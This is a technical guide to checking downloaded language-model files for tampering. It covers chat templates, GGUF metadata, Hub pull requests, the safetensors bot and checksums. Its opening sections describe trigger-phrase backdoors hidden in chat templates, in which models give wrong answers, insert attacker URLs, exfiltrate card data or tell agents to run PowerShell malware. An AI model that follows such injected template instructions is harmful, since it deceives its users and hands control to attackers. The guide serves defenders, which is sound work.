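Chat templates are written in Jinja, which has conditions and loops. A template can appear in chat_template.jinja or as an entry in tokenizer_config.json. If both exist, Transformers uses chat_template.jinja, so adding that file overrides the template in tokenizer_config.json even though the diff shows no change to that entry.

Ordinary templates contain conditions on who wrote a message, whether tools are available and whether the model should reason before answering. Many also have a default system prompt, the opening text that tells a model how to behave. The reviewer should look for conditions that depend on what the user wrote, sentences addressed to the model, web addresses and commands. Some of these have innocent uses. For instance, templates for reasoning models search earlier answers for the tags that mark the model's reasoning, to remove the reasoning.

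Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how much an altered template can do. They added fewer than ten lines to each template and left the weights alone. The result behaves as follows:

```
if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase:
    hidden instruction + original template's output
otherwise:
    original template's output
```

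The two templates produce the same text unless a conversation contains the trigger phrase, so a reviewer could run both on a thousand sample conversations and find no difference. Reading the source is more reliable, because the phrase normally has to be somewhere in the template.

The study covers eighteen models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions: the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger phrase. The altered template contained a hidden instruction to give wrong but plausible answers. With the original template and no trigger, the average accuracy was 89.6%. Using only the trigger or only the altered template changed this by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%, ranging from 4.4% for GPT-OSS to 25.3% for the Qwen models.

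In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so in about 90% of answers when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model included it without both the trigger and the altered template. Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that run a model: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average, as expected when every engine runs the same template.

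An altered template can do more damage if the model controls an agent, which can take actions as well as write text. In one demonstration, a web-browsing agent sent the user's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. In another, a coding agent inserted a link to a hostile script into the web application it was building and didn't mention it. These trials were few, but two larger benchmarks gave similar results for some models. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded in 60.9% of runs with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it succeeded in at most 0.8%. Qwen3 sometimes ran out of tokens while reasoning, before it could act, so its lower figure isn't good evidence that it was safer.

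The abstract slightly overstates the result in saying that the attack got past every defence the benchmarks offered. On the other benchmark, Agent Security Bench, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%. But it also reduced the agent's success on its ordinary tasks to zero, so nobody would use it. The results don't show whether much larger models would follow such instructions as readily.

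### Templates inside GGUF files

In a repository with safetensors weights, a template edit shows up as a few changed lines of text. In a GGUF file the template is part of the metadata, so the commit for the same edit looks just like one that replaces the weights. To see what changed, the reviewer has to extract the metadata from both versions:

```
import sys, hashlib
from gguf import GGUFReader

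for key, field in sorted(GGUFReader(sys.argv[1]).fields.items()):
    value = field.contents()
    if isinstance(value, list):
        value = hashlib.sha256(repr(value).encode()).hexdigest()
    print(key, "=", value)
```

After saving this as meta.py, the reviewer can compare the two files:

```
diff <(python meta.py old.gguf) <(python meta.py new.gguf)
```

The script prints numbers and text, including the template, in full. It hashes long lists such as the vocabulary. If only the template changed, the diff shows the edited lines and the tensor hashes from llama-gguf-hash stay the same.

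When someone else has converted a model to GGUF, there is no older version of the file by the original author to compare it with, so the reviewer should compare its template with the one in the author's repository. Converters often fix or adapt templates, so the reviewer should read any differences before drawing a conclusion. Many repositories share the same template, which leaves relatively few to learn. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026, an average of one for every 58 repositories. A template that appears in only one repository deserves a closer look.

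Checking a template requires extracting it from the model file. Pillar Security (2025), the company where Fogel works, warned that an attacker can make a repository's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains another. A repository may offer the same model at six levels of precision, each in a file with its own template, so all six need checking. This doesn't require downloading all the weights, because the metadata is at the start of each file. A script for an earlier survey of templates, listed on Ecosyste.ms, requested only those bytes. llama.cpp users can also override the embedded template with one they have reviewed, using the option `--chat-template-file`.

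### The Mir2k models

The scan that found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 was Düzgün's, on November 26, 2026. All five contained GGUF models with altered templates. Two belonged to an account called Mir2k, which first uploaded files that seemed to work normally and edited their templates later. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives this sequence:

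1. On November 22, Mir2k created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people expected to come out soon.
2. Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models with clean templates. Each file had an 11.47 MB Windows program called ollie in the unread space after the last tensor.
3. On November 26, Mir2k replaced both templates twice. The new templates told the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. A user who pasted in the command would extract the program from the model file and start it. The first version looked for the model in one particular folder, and the second searched all of the user's folders.

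Once running, ollie could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the screen, and mine cryptocurrency. Loading the model didn't start it.

Accounts of the upload dates differ. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives November 22 and 24. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives November 14 and 16, which can't be right if Mir2k created the repositories on November 22. Düzgün says the template changes came on November 26, days after the uploads.

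| Check | At upload | On November 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit history | A new account with twelve empty repositories | Two replacements of each GGUF file |
| Embedded template | Nothing suspicious | New instructions to the model, with a command |
| Bytes after the last tensor | Millions, where at most 31 would be normal | Still millions |
| Tensor hashes, compared with the previous version | No previous version | No change |
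| SHA-256 hash on the repository's page | Matches the download | Matches the new download |

Only the check for extra bytes would have exposed the files from the start. A reviewer who had approved them by reading the template would have needed to reread it on November 26, and nothing in the commit would have indicated that the template had changed. Pinning the earlier commit would have kept out the PowerShell command but not the hidden program. A user who noticed that an old download no longer matched the newest version might have assumed the old one was damaged and replaced it with the version containing the dangerous template.

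The two Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458 downloads by November 27. The other three malicious models, from the account timdedid, had 482 between them, for a total of 2,428. This is not a count of victims, because one person can download a model several times and many of the Mir2k downloads may have come before the template changed. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the total rose to 2,807 before Hugging Face removed the models.

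When a user's message contained a common phrase, the timdedid models' chat templates inserted a fake system instruction that told any agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script. The models themselves had no hidden program. The three files were identical byte for byte, although their repositories had different names, so comparing the hashes on the repository pages would have shown that they were the same model. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but that one of the files was still available from Ollama. KIberblick identified it from the SHA-256 hash in Ollama's manifest, without downloading the model.

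### What automatic scanners look for

The Hub's scanners raised no alert on the Mir2k files, according to ThreatRoundup, and the second of JFrog's fake models drew no warning either. Scanners mostly check for known malware, dangerous pickle instructions and templates that try to run code outside the template engine, all of which the attackers avoided in both cases.

Antivirus programs recognise malware partly by characteristic sequences of bytes. One Mir2k file had about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed the program. The program in the other file was compressed, which removed the sequences a scanner would recognise. GGUF files don't contain pickle instructions. JFrog's second fake model had no weights and therefore no pickle file to scan. Its malicious code was in Python files, which many legitimate repositories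 also have.

Template scanners look for templates that run code. JFrog notes only one publicly known case in which loading a GGUF model could run code through its template, which affected versions of the library llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72. But the Mir2k and timdedid templates stayed within the template language and only added text. A scanner cannot easily distinguish a sentence that tells the model to print a command from a default system prompt. Fogel and colleagues' altered templates also passed all of the Hub's automatic scans, and *BadTemplate* (2026), a second study of the same kind of attack, found Hugging Face's detection largely ineffective.

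In June 2025, Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Neither treated it as a vulnerability in its platform, which left users to do the checking.

Newer tools examine the template's text or compare it with the original. Düzgün published gguf-radar, which looks for suspicious templates and extra bytes without running the model, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Another tool, on the Python package index PyPI, compares a GGUF file's template with the original model's. If it can't run a check, it reports a partial result instead of marking the file as clean.

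The tools' results depend heavily on what they count as malicious. *Canary*, an undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates and no false positives, while Düzgün found five malicious models in a scan that included 226,310 GGUF repositories. Some of the 24 may have disappeared before Düzgün's scan, or the two studies may have defined "malicious" differently. Neither number includes attacks that both tools would miss, such as swapping two words in the tokenizer.

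## Reading issues, discussions and pull requests

A commit shows what changed, but its message is often too short to explain why. If the author explained the change anywhere, it is probably in the repository's public discussions, which also contain reports from users who noticed a change in a model's behavior. GitHub separates problem reports, which it calls issues, from pull requests. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains that the Hub puts both in one list under a repository's Community tab and calls an item without proposed changes a discussion.

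### Matching commits to pull requests

The reviewer starts with the commits that changed weights, configuration files or code after release, and looks for an explanation of each. The Hub's command-line tool can print the discussions:

```
hf discussions list OWNER/MODEL --status all
hf discussions list OWNER/MODEL --kind pull_request --status merged
hf discussions info OWNER/MODEL 21 --comments
hf discussions diff OWNER/MODEL 21
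```

Without `--status all`, the first command lists only open items, so it omits any complaint the owner has closed. The last two commands print the comments on item 21 and its proposed changes.

When an owner merges a pull request, its number usually appears in the commit's title, as in "fix config.json (#1)". But anyone who can push a commit can type such a number, so an intruder could borrow one from an unrelated pull request. The Hub keeps its own record of the commit that each merge produced. The Python functions in Hugging Face's *Interact with Discussions and Pull Requests* can retrieve it:

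```
import re
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

api, repo = HfApi(), "OWNER/MODEL"
words = re.compile("checksum|sha256|hash|mismatch|corrupt|gibberish|"
                   "different output|virus|malware", re.I)

for d in api.get_repo_discussions(repo, discussion_status="all"):
    x = api.get_discussion_details(repo, d.num)
    if x.status == "merged":
        by = [e.author for e in x.events
              if getattr(e, "new_status", "") == "merged"]
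        print("merged", x.num, x.merge_commit_oid, x.author, by, x.title)
    text = " ".join([x.title] + [getattr(e, "content", "") or ""
                                 for e in x.events])
    if words.search(text):
        print("read", x.num, x.status, x.title)
```

For each merged pull request, the script prints the number, title and commit hash, and who opened and merged it. If a commit's hash is missing from this output, somebody probably pushed it straight to the main branch, or the owner has rewritten the history since the merge. The script also marks discussions that contain words such as "checksum" or "gibberish" for the reviewer to read.

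`git show HASH` prints what a merged commit changed, which is useful when the title is as vague as "Update model (#84)", from the history of Microsoft's Phi-3. If the same account opened and merged a pull request, perhaps nobody else looked at it. That is common in small projects, but it means the pull request number in a commit's title is not evidence that a second person reviewed the change.

### A harmless correction to Phi-4

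Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter language model, needed a correction soon after its release. Readers can follow the public discussion from the first report to the commit that made the correction.

A model stops writing when it produces a token that its settings list as an end token. Phi-4 has one token for the end of a text and another for the end of a turn in a conversation. Daniel and Michael (2025) reported on January 10, in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes*, that the tokenizer's settings named the end-of-text token instead of the end-of-turn token. The same token served as padding, which could make a fine-tuned model write without stopping. A third fault was in the chat template, which added the opening of the model's reply whether or not the software requested it. Daniel and Michael, who develop the fine-tuning program Unsloth, had already published repaired copies.

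gugarosa submitted the correction from a Microsoft account as pull request 21, *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, without a description. The explanation is in the comments, where one of the Unsloth developers linked to their report. gugarosa replied that Microsoft was running extra tests to make sure the model lost no abilities. Another user asked whether a new end token could make the model stop too early or write incoherently. gugarosa answered that Microsoft had fine-tuned the model with the end-of-turn token, but that earlier training had used the other one, which could cause such problems. The tests were partly meant to check for this, and gugarosa later merged the change.

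The merge produced commit 6fbb3d3, which appears beside Microsoft's *generation_config.json*. The title mentions only the tokenizer, but the commit also changed the end tokens in this file. The comments discuss using spare token 87 for padding, but the merged version uses spare token 85. Neither difference is sinister, but a reviewer who read only the title and comments would have missed both. The user gugarosa opened pull request 36 under the same title and closed it without merging it, so a pull request's number identifies it more reliably than its title.

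Several things make this explanation checkable. The report is older than the change and is on a website that Microsoft doesn't control. It names the faulty settings and their symptoms, so anyone can run the old revision and look for them. Other people also recorded the commit's full hash. One user did so in *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, complaining that the fix had taken almost a month and that many people would never replace their faulty copies. Another cited it in *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a discussion in the repository of a modified Phi-4. Microsoft can't edit that discussion, so the hash would still be there if Microsoft rewrote its repository's history.

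Meta's Llama 3 had a similar fault, and the explanations vary in quality. In *Update generation_config.json*, a user showed that the chat template ended each turn with a token that the settings didn't list as an end token, so the model kept writing. The user omarkilani reported the same fault in *Please add … as a stop token to the HF config*, but the answer was "Fixed!" with no commit hash, so a reviewer would have to guess the commit from its date. But in *Fix eos_token in tokenizer_config.json*, hypocoristique gave the full hash of Meta's correction in another repository.

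The Phi-4 correction turned out to be partly wrong. In 2026, gugarosa, in *Restore … as a stop token in generation_config*, proposed undoing the change to the end tokens. The Hub counts four added lines and one removed line, which is exactly what the described change requires:

```
-  "eos_token_id": 100265,
+  "eos_token_id": [
+    100257,
+    100265
+  ],
```

This time the description is detailed. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", the model gives the end-of-text token (100257) a probability of 0.72 and the end-of-turn token (100265) a probability of 0.27. Software that always picks the most likely token therefore picks the end-of-text token, which no longer stops the model, and unrelated text follows until the length limit. The fault appeared in two versions of Transformers and two of vLLM, according to the proposal on Hugging Face. A reviewer whose computer has enough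 memory to run the model can repeat the test. The 2025 change was still an honest revision, made after a public report and some testing, so a user's complaint about worse output is weak evidence of tampering.

### The safetensors conversion service

Hugging Face runs a service that converts pickle weights to safetensors. Anyone can enter the name of any public repository, and the service opens a pull request there from the SFconvertbot account. A maintainer can therefore receive a new weights file from an official account at a stranger's request.

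In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could abuse the service that converts models to the safetensors format. The service loaded submitted pickle files without blocking the code inside them, so a malicious model could take control of the conversion program. The attacker could then have obtained the access token of the service's bot and opened pull requests in the bot's name on any repository, or altered models that other people submitted later. HiddenLayer confirmed the weakness by testing but did not take the token.

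HiddenLayer claims that maintainers widely accepted the bot's changes without dispute. Its examples include a Google image model with 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, where Google had merged the bot's pull request but rejected another that edited the model card. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model.

Most maintainers, however, ignored the bot. Casey and colleagues collected about 43,600 of the service's pull requests and found that 83.5% were still open and only 13.9% merged. The merged share rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Maintainers merged 93% of the pull requests made by Hugging Face staff. The bot had much more influence on older models that were still in use. In a sample of 1,032 such repositories, 95.7% of the commits that added safetensors files were merges of its pull requests, so HiddenLayer was right to worry about popular models.

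Casey and colleagues found only 27 conversion pull requests with at least two comments written by humans. A key concern in them was whether the new file worked, and some users reported corrupted files or worse results. Titles on the conversion service's Hugging Face discussion page include "Converting LLaMa 2 bin files to safetensors changes the output" and "PR was sent with missing weight". These look like ordinary conversion bugs, but a malicious replacement could produce the same complaints.

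HiddenLayer told Hugging Face before publishing, to give it time to shut the service down or add safeguards. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published an account of what it changed, so it's hard to say how well it has since separated the bot's token from the files being converted. Casey and colleagues noticed 131 conversions on a single day, March 27, 2024, and suggest that a repaired version of the service might explain them, but had no direct evidence. The service was running in June 2024, whether or not it had been shut down before then.

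A reviewer can still check the old merges by comparing the tensors in both formats, because 98.7% of the repositories that used the service in Casey and colleagues' sample had kept their original PyTorch files. The bot's name on a commit is a reason to run this comparison.

### Loading an unmerged pull request by mistake

An open pull request can affect users even if the owner never accepts it, because anyone who requests its revision, such as refs/pr/42, gets its files. A normal clone leaves them out, but a reviewer can fetch them on purpose:

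```
git fetch origin refs/pr/42:pr/42
git diff origin/main...pr/42
```

Some users want to load files from a pull request that hasn't been merged. In *How to refer to a model in a pull request?*, GeroldMeisinger asked how to load a converted model from the bot's open pull request, and a reply pointed to the download guide. Others may copy a command from a forum without noticing that it ends in `--revision refs/pr/42`. They may not realize they are using unmerged files, because the address still contains the author's name and the model may work perfectly.

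Software can also choose a pull request by itself. In late 2023, the commit *Make using safetensors files automated* added this feature to the Transformers library. If a user required safetensors files and the repository had none, the library looked for an open pull request that contained them and loaded the weights from there. If there was no such pull request, it called the conversion service to create one. An attacker who could open pull requests in the bot's name might therefore have delivered tampered weights to some users even if no maintainer merged the pull request. Later versions of the library may behave differently.

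To find such downloads, the reviewer can run `hf cache ls --revisions` and look for `refs/pr/` in the last column. `hf cache verify` doesn't reveal the problem when run with the same pull request as the revision, because it compares the files with that pull request's hashes.

### GitHub as a second record

Many developers keep a model's code on GitHub and its weights on the Hub. An intruder with a stolen Hub token can't necessarily write to GitHub, so the GitHub repository can serve as a second record. If both contain the same Python file, one command compares them:

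```
git diff --no-index github/modeling_example.py hub/modeling_example.py
```

A model's Hugging Face and GitHub repositories are often updated at different times for innocent reasons. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* covers 904 models in 325 families, with each family sharing a GitHub repository. The researchers sorted the families into eight patterns of activity. In the most common pattern, which described 39.4% of families, activity in the two repositories overlapped little, delays were long, and one repository often became inactive while work continued in the other. On average, activity on Hugging Face came 15.82 days after activity on GitHub.

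For example, the Hub repository for an Indonesian version of the language model BERT had no activity between June 23 and September 22, 2020, while the author updated the code, model names and training script on GitHub. Only some of these changes later reached the Hub. However, the study compares when commits were made, not what they contain, so the 15.82 days do not measure the delay between a particular fix on GitHub and the same fix on the Hub.

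| Where the change appears | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Same lines on both sites | Probably an honest revision, unless one stolen account or automatic job can write to both |
| GitHub only | Usually a delay or an abandoned copy |
| Hub only, in code that GitHub also has | Needs an explanation, though the author may have adapted the code for the Hub |
| Hub only, in the weights | Very little, because GitHub repositories seldom contain them |

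The study recommends automatic jobs that update the Hub when code changes on GitHub. The jobs would make mismatches rarer and therefore more informative. But they would also make the two records less independent, since someone who broke into the GitHub repository could change both.

### Missing and hidden explanations

Many commits have no pull request because their authors push directly to the main branch. In a copy of the Phi-3 commit list at the security company Protect AI, one change to the tokenizer's settings has a pull request number (54), but a related change to tokenizer.json by the same author has none. Without a pull request, the reviewer has only the commit message and the diff to examine, but the missing number is not a sign of tampering.

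Owners also control much of the discussion. On the Hub, anyone with write access can close a report, edit a comment or lock a discussion against new replies. An edited comment keeps a link to its earlier versions, but hiding a comment is permanent, and nobody can read it afterwards. An owner can also disable discussions and pull requests for the whole repository. Since February 2026, GitHub has let owners turn off pull requests, which also hides the existing ones, according to its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). GitHub presents this as useful for mirrors and read-only projects, so a missing pull requests tab often has an innocent explanation.

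An intruder who has taken over the owner's account has the same powers and could hide the first warnings. A reviewer who depends on a model can save its discussions along with the commit hash:

```
hf discussions info OWNER/MODEL 21 --comments --format json > 21.json
```

In the Python library, each comment also has a `hidden` field, so a script can count the comments that someone has removed from view.

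People rarely download most models on the Hub, so a repository without complaints may have no attentive users. Even with a popular model, most users would not notice a backdoor that needs a trigger phrase.

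## Checking a download against published checksums

When an author publishes a file's checksum, anyone can check their copy against it with one command. The calculation is reliable, so how much to trust the result depends mostly on where the checksum came from.

### Computing and comparing the hashes

The user first finds the author's checksum, then computes the hash of the local file. Linux, macOS and Windows all include a tool for this:

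```
Linux      sha256sum FILE
macOS      shasum -a 256 FILE
Windows    Get-FileHash FILE -Algorithm SHA256
```

The Windows command is for PowerShell. In the older Command Prompt, `certutil -hashfile FILE SHA256` gives the same hash. If the author has published a 32-character MD5 checksum, the commands are `md5sum FILE`, `md5 FILE` and `Get-FileHash FILE -Algorithm MD5`.

All the characters have to match, and people are bad at checking this by eye. *A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification* (Meylan, Cherubini and colleagues, 2020) used an eye-tracker to follow the gaze of 40 people as they verified downloads. Participants typically looked back and forth between the two values about ten times, but more than a third still missed a mismatch. They paid more attention to the first digits than to the rest. An attacker can exploit this by changing a few unimportant bytes of a malicious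 file until the first eight characters of its hash match the published checksum. That takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in minutes, but no computer can make enough attempts to match all 64 characters.

It is safer to let the computer compare the values. The first two commands below need two spaces between the checksum and the file name. They print "OK" for a match, and the third prints "True".

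```
Linux      echo "CHECKSUM  FILE" | sha256sum -c
macOS      echo "CHECKSUM  FILE" | shasum -a 256 -c
Windows    (Get-FileHash FILE -Algorithm SHA256).Hash -eq "CHECKSUM"
```

A model has many files, and a careful author publishes a list with one checksum and file name per line, often called SHA256SUMS. On Linux, `sha256sum --strict -c SHA256SUMS` checks the whole list. Without `--strict`, the tool only warns about a line it can't read and can still report success overall. The macOS command is `shasum -a 256 -c SHA256SUMS`. PowerShell needs a short script:

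```
Get-Content SHA256SUMS | ForEach-Object {
    $want, $name = $_ -split '\s+\*?', 2
    $got = (Get-FileHash -LiteralPath $name -Algorithm SHA256).Hash
    "$name  $($got -eq $want)"
}
```

Hashing the 595 GB of Kimi K2.7 Code takes about 20 minutes on a disk that reads 500 MB per second. The small files, which include the chat template and any Python code, add no noticeable time, so there is no reason to skip them. If the author published checksums only for the weights, the user has to check the small files another way, such as against a trusted commit hash.

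These tools check only the files on the list. On Linux or macOS, the following commands compare the list with what is in the folder:

```
find -L . -type f ! -path './.cache/*' ! -path './.git/*' \
    ! -name SHA256SUMS | sed 's|^\./||' | sort > /tmp/present
sed -E 's/^[0-9a-fA-F]+ [ *]//; s|^\./||' SHA256SUMS | sort > /tmp/listed
diff /tmp/listed /tmp/present
```

A line that starts with ">" lists a file without a checksum. If it is a Python file, the user should find out where it came from before loading the model.

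### A sharded model and the pointer mistake

Suppose that an author's website has a SHA256SUMS list for a model with four shards of about 5 GB each. A user clones the repository, saves the list in the same folder and runs the check:

```
$ sha256sum --strict -c SHA256SUMS
chat_template.jinja: OK
config.json: OK
generation_config.json: OK
model-00001-of-00004.safetensors: FAILED
model-00002-of-00004.safetensors: FAILED
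model-00003-of-00004.safetensors: FAILED
model-00004-of-00004.safetensors: FAILED
model.safetensors.index.json: OK
tokenizer_config.json: OK
sha256sum: WARNING: 4 computed checksums did NOT match
```

Retraining would also change every shard and leave the small files alone, so the pattern doesn't identify the cause. The file sizes do:

```
$ wc -c *.safetensors
 135 model-00001-of-00004.safetensors
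 135 model-00002-of-00004.safetensors
 135 model-00003-of-00004.safetensors
 135 model-00004-of-00004.safetensors
 540 total
```

The user has hashed four pointer files instead of the weights. This happens when someone clones a repository without Git LFS, or with the setting that skips large files. Running `git lfs pull` replaces the pointers with the real shards, and the user can then repeat the check.

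The pointers are useful before that download, because each one contains the SHA-256 hash of its shard. This command prints it:

```
sed -n 's/^oid sha256://p' model-00001-of-00004.safetensors
```

If the output matches the author's checksum, the commit refers to the right file, and the user knows this before downloading 20 GB. The shard itself still needs checking after the download.

Authors can also hash the pointers by mistake when they create the list. Every user with the real weights then gets four failures, while a user who has only the pointers passes every check. A user can test for this by hashing the pointer with `git show COMMIT:FILE | sha256sum`. If the result equals the published value, the author hashed the pointer. The list is still usable because the pointer's hash covers the shard's hash inside it, so the user only has to hash the shard and compare the result with the hash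 in the pointer.

### Where authors publish checksums

Meta supplies a file called checklist.chk with the weights of models downloaded from its own site. The one for Llama 3.2 1B is 156 bytes long, exactly enough for three lines of MD5 checksums, which would cover the weights, the tokenizer and the settings. The command `llama model verify-download` compares the downloaded files with this list. In a code comment, Meta's programmers describe the MD5 check as "not for security purposes" and include a reminder to switch to SHA-256.

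Publishing the checklist separately from the weights would help more than replacing MD5. Both now arrive in the same download, so whoever can replace one can probably replace the other. The command also checks only the files on the checklist, so it ignores any extra files in the folder and would print "All files verified successfully!" if the checklist were empty.

Some authors put the hash in the code that downloads the model. The code for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, contains the full SHA-256 hash of each weights file and stops with an error if a new download doesn't match. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), about speech recognition in Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, describes download helpers that reject a file with the wrong hash. This is a good arrangement if the code and the weights are on different servers, since users don't have to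 remember to check the weights.

Other authors put part of the hash in the file name. PyTorch's image model ResNet-50 has a weights file called resnet50-0676ba61.pth, and the last eight characters before the extension are the start of its SHA-256 hash. Eight characters are enough to detect damage, but a determined attacker could produce a file that matches them, just as one could fool the participants who read only the first digits. PyTorch's download function compares these characters with the downloaded file's hash only if the calling code sets `check_hash=True`. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub repositories, performs no integrity checks of its own. Any check therefore depends on the code each model's author has written.

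A checksum file inside the model repository is easy to make and find. It helps most when the user got the files indirectly, for instance through a mirror or a colleague's hard drive.

In 2017, the most popular source of trained models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page with links to 39 models. Each model typically had a GitHub description with a download address and a SHA-1 hash, and the weights were on another server. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on hidden behaviours in neural networks, reports that 22 of the linked descriptions had no hash. For one model, Network in Network, the hash didn't match the weights. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. The researchers guessed that the model's author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash.

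Papers are a promising place to look for checksums because they are hard to change after publication. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) comes with a list of every model used, with the commit, the SHA-256 hash of each file and the date of access. Researchers record these details to make their results repeatable, but anyone who later downloads the same models can also check their files against this outside record. Most papers are less helpful. Jiang and colleagues noticed that model pages often refer readers to a paper for performance figures, without any assurance that the figures are for the same model.

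No one seems to have counted how many authors on the Hub publish checksums. The share who do can't be higher than the share who document their models, and in 2022 the ninth most downloaded model, SpanBERT, had no model card. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022) examined the security features of eight model hubs in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* and judged the existing defences insufficient.

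The closest figures are for ordinary software. In a four-month experiment with 134 people, Meylan and colleagues found checksums on about 0.01% of the websites that linked to programs. *An Empirical Study of the Usage of Checksums for Web Downloads* (2023) started from 8.5 million web pages and assembled 277 that had checksums. The researchers picked those pages for variety, so the two numbers don't give a rate. Weak hash functions were common on the pages they studied, and a "non-negligible proportion" of checksums didn't match their files. Model authors may well do better, since the Hub computes hashes for them, but those hashes are on the same platform as the files.

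### What a match proves

A matching checksum proves that the local file is identical to the one used to create the published checksum. It doesn't show who made that file or whether it is safe. Germany's federal office for information security, the BSI, likewise advises the public that a checksum verifies the data, not the trustworthiness of the sender.

The original file can also be wrong by accident. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, used many saved versions of the model Pythia-2.8B. The researchers first hashed each file and required all the hashes within a series to differ. They found some of the same weights published under two labels, the standard version and a second version trained on data without duplicates. A checksum made from the mislabelled file would have matched every download of it.

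A checksum can reveal tampering only if it is stored somewhere the attacker couldn't change it. Suppose an intruder steals an author's upload token for the Hub and replaces one shard. Whether a user notices depends on which of four places the checksum comes from.

If the checksums are stored in the same repository as the model, an intruder who replaces a model file can update SHA256SUMS in the same commit, and the altered file will pass the check. The check can still catch a damaged download or a bad mirror, but it can't detect tampering in the repository itself.

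If the checksum is elsewhere on the same platform, for example in another of the author's repositories, the check works when the intruder's token gives access only to the model's repository. It fails if the intruder controls the whole account or has broken into the platform. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, but users without independent hashes had to rely on the company's statement.

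If the checksum is on the author's own website, the intruder needs a second break-in to replace it. Meylan and colleagues assume in their analysis that the developer controls the page with the checksum and the attacker controls only the server with the file. But one stolen laptop can hold the passwords for both, and a website that automatically copies its checksums from the Hub will copy the intruder's too. The check's usefulness depends on how often someone who can replace the file can also replace the checksum. If 30% of intruders could do both, the check would catch the other 70%, however rare break-ins to the website are in general.

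If the user or a third party recorded the checksum before the intrusion, the intruder can't change it by editing anything of the author's. This check also detects changes by the author, including honest ones. However, it can't detect a change from before the recording, so the earlier somebody made the record, the better. A user who finds no published checksum can create a record at the first download:

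```
find -L . -type f ! -path './.cache/*' ! -path './.git/*' \
    -exec sha256sum {} + > ~/MODEL.sha256
```

On macOS, `shasum -a 256` replaces `sha256sum`. The user should keep a copy of this list on another machine, since anyone who can alter the model on disk may also be able to alter the list.

| Source of the checksum | Intruder with the author's upload token | Intruder at the hosting platform | Author who changes the file and updates the checksum |
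|---|---|---|---|
| Same repository | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Same platform, elsewhere | Detected if the token doesn't reach it | Missed | Missed |
| Author's own website | Detected, unless the intruder controls the site too | Detected | Missed |
| Earlier record by the user or a third party | Detected if the record is older than the change | Detected if the record is older than the change | Detected |

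Two matching sources may not be independent. Identical hashes on the Hub and ModelScope are good evidence against tampering if different people uploaded the copies at different times, but much weaker evidence if one person or script uploaded both.

### Two imitation repositories

In both of these 2026 cases, a user who took the checksum from the page with the download would have got a match.

OpenAI released its Privacy Filter in April as openai/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News. An imitation repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, copied the model card, including its links to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an instruction to run start.bat or loader.py. Checking loader.py against the Hub's record for that repository, for instance with `hf cache verify`, would only have confirmed that the download matched the malicious file in the repository.

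The loader contained a function called `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, which, according to HiddenLayer, fetched the attackers' commands and checked nothing. Users should therefore compare checksums with the operating system's own tools, never with a script from the repository they are testing.

OpenAI's repository would have been the right place to get the hashes, but checking only the weights against them might not have been enough. An imitator can include the genuine weights, which match the published checksums, and add one malicious file. Searching for files without a published checksum exposes the added file.

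HiddenLayer also published the SHA-256 hashes of the malicious files, so people can search their disks for them. A match is strong evidence of infection, but a disk with no matches could easily still be infected, because malicious files can differ in hash while doing nearly the same thing. HiddenLayer found a second loader.py under another account with nearly identical functions and a completely different hash.

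The second case began in September 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarises findings by the company Pluto Security about 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, Alibaba's language model, and their Python code ran if the user had allowed remote code. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained only a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner, with no working model.

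A hash from that page would have matched the script. The user would have needed a checksum from Alibaba, and searching for one would probably have exposed the fake, because a name like "qwen2-tiny" can sound official without belonging to any official model. Checking a second platform might not have helped, since accounts linked to the attacker were on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. Both platforms removed those accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared on Hugging Face a few days later.

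### Confirming the author's repository

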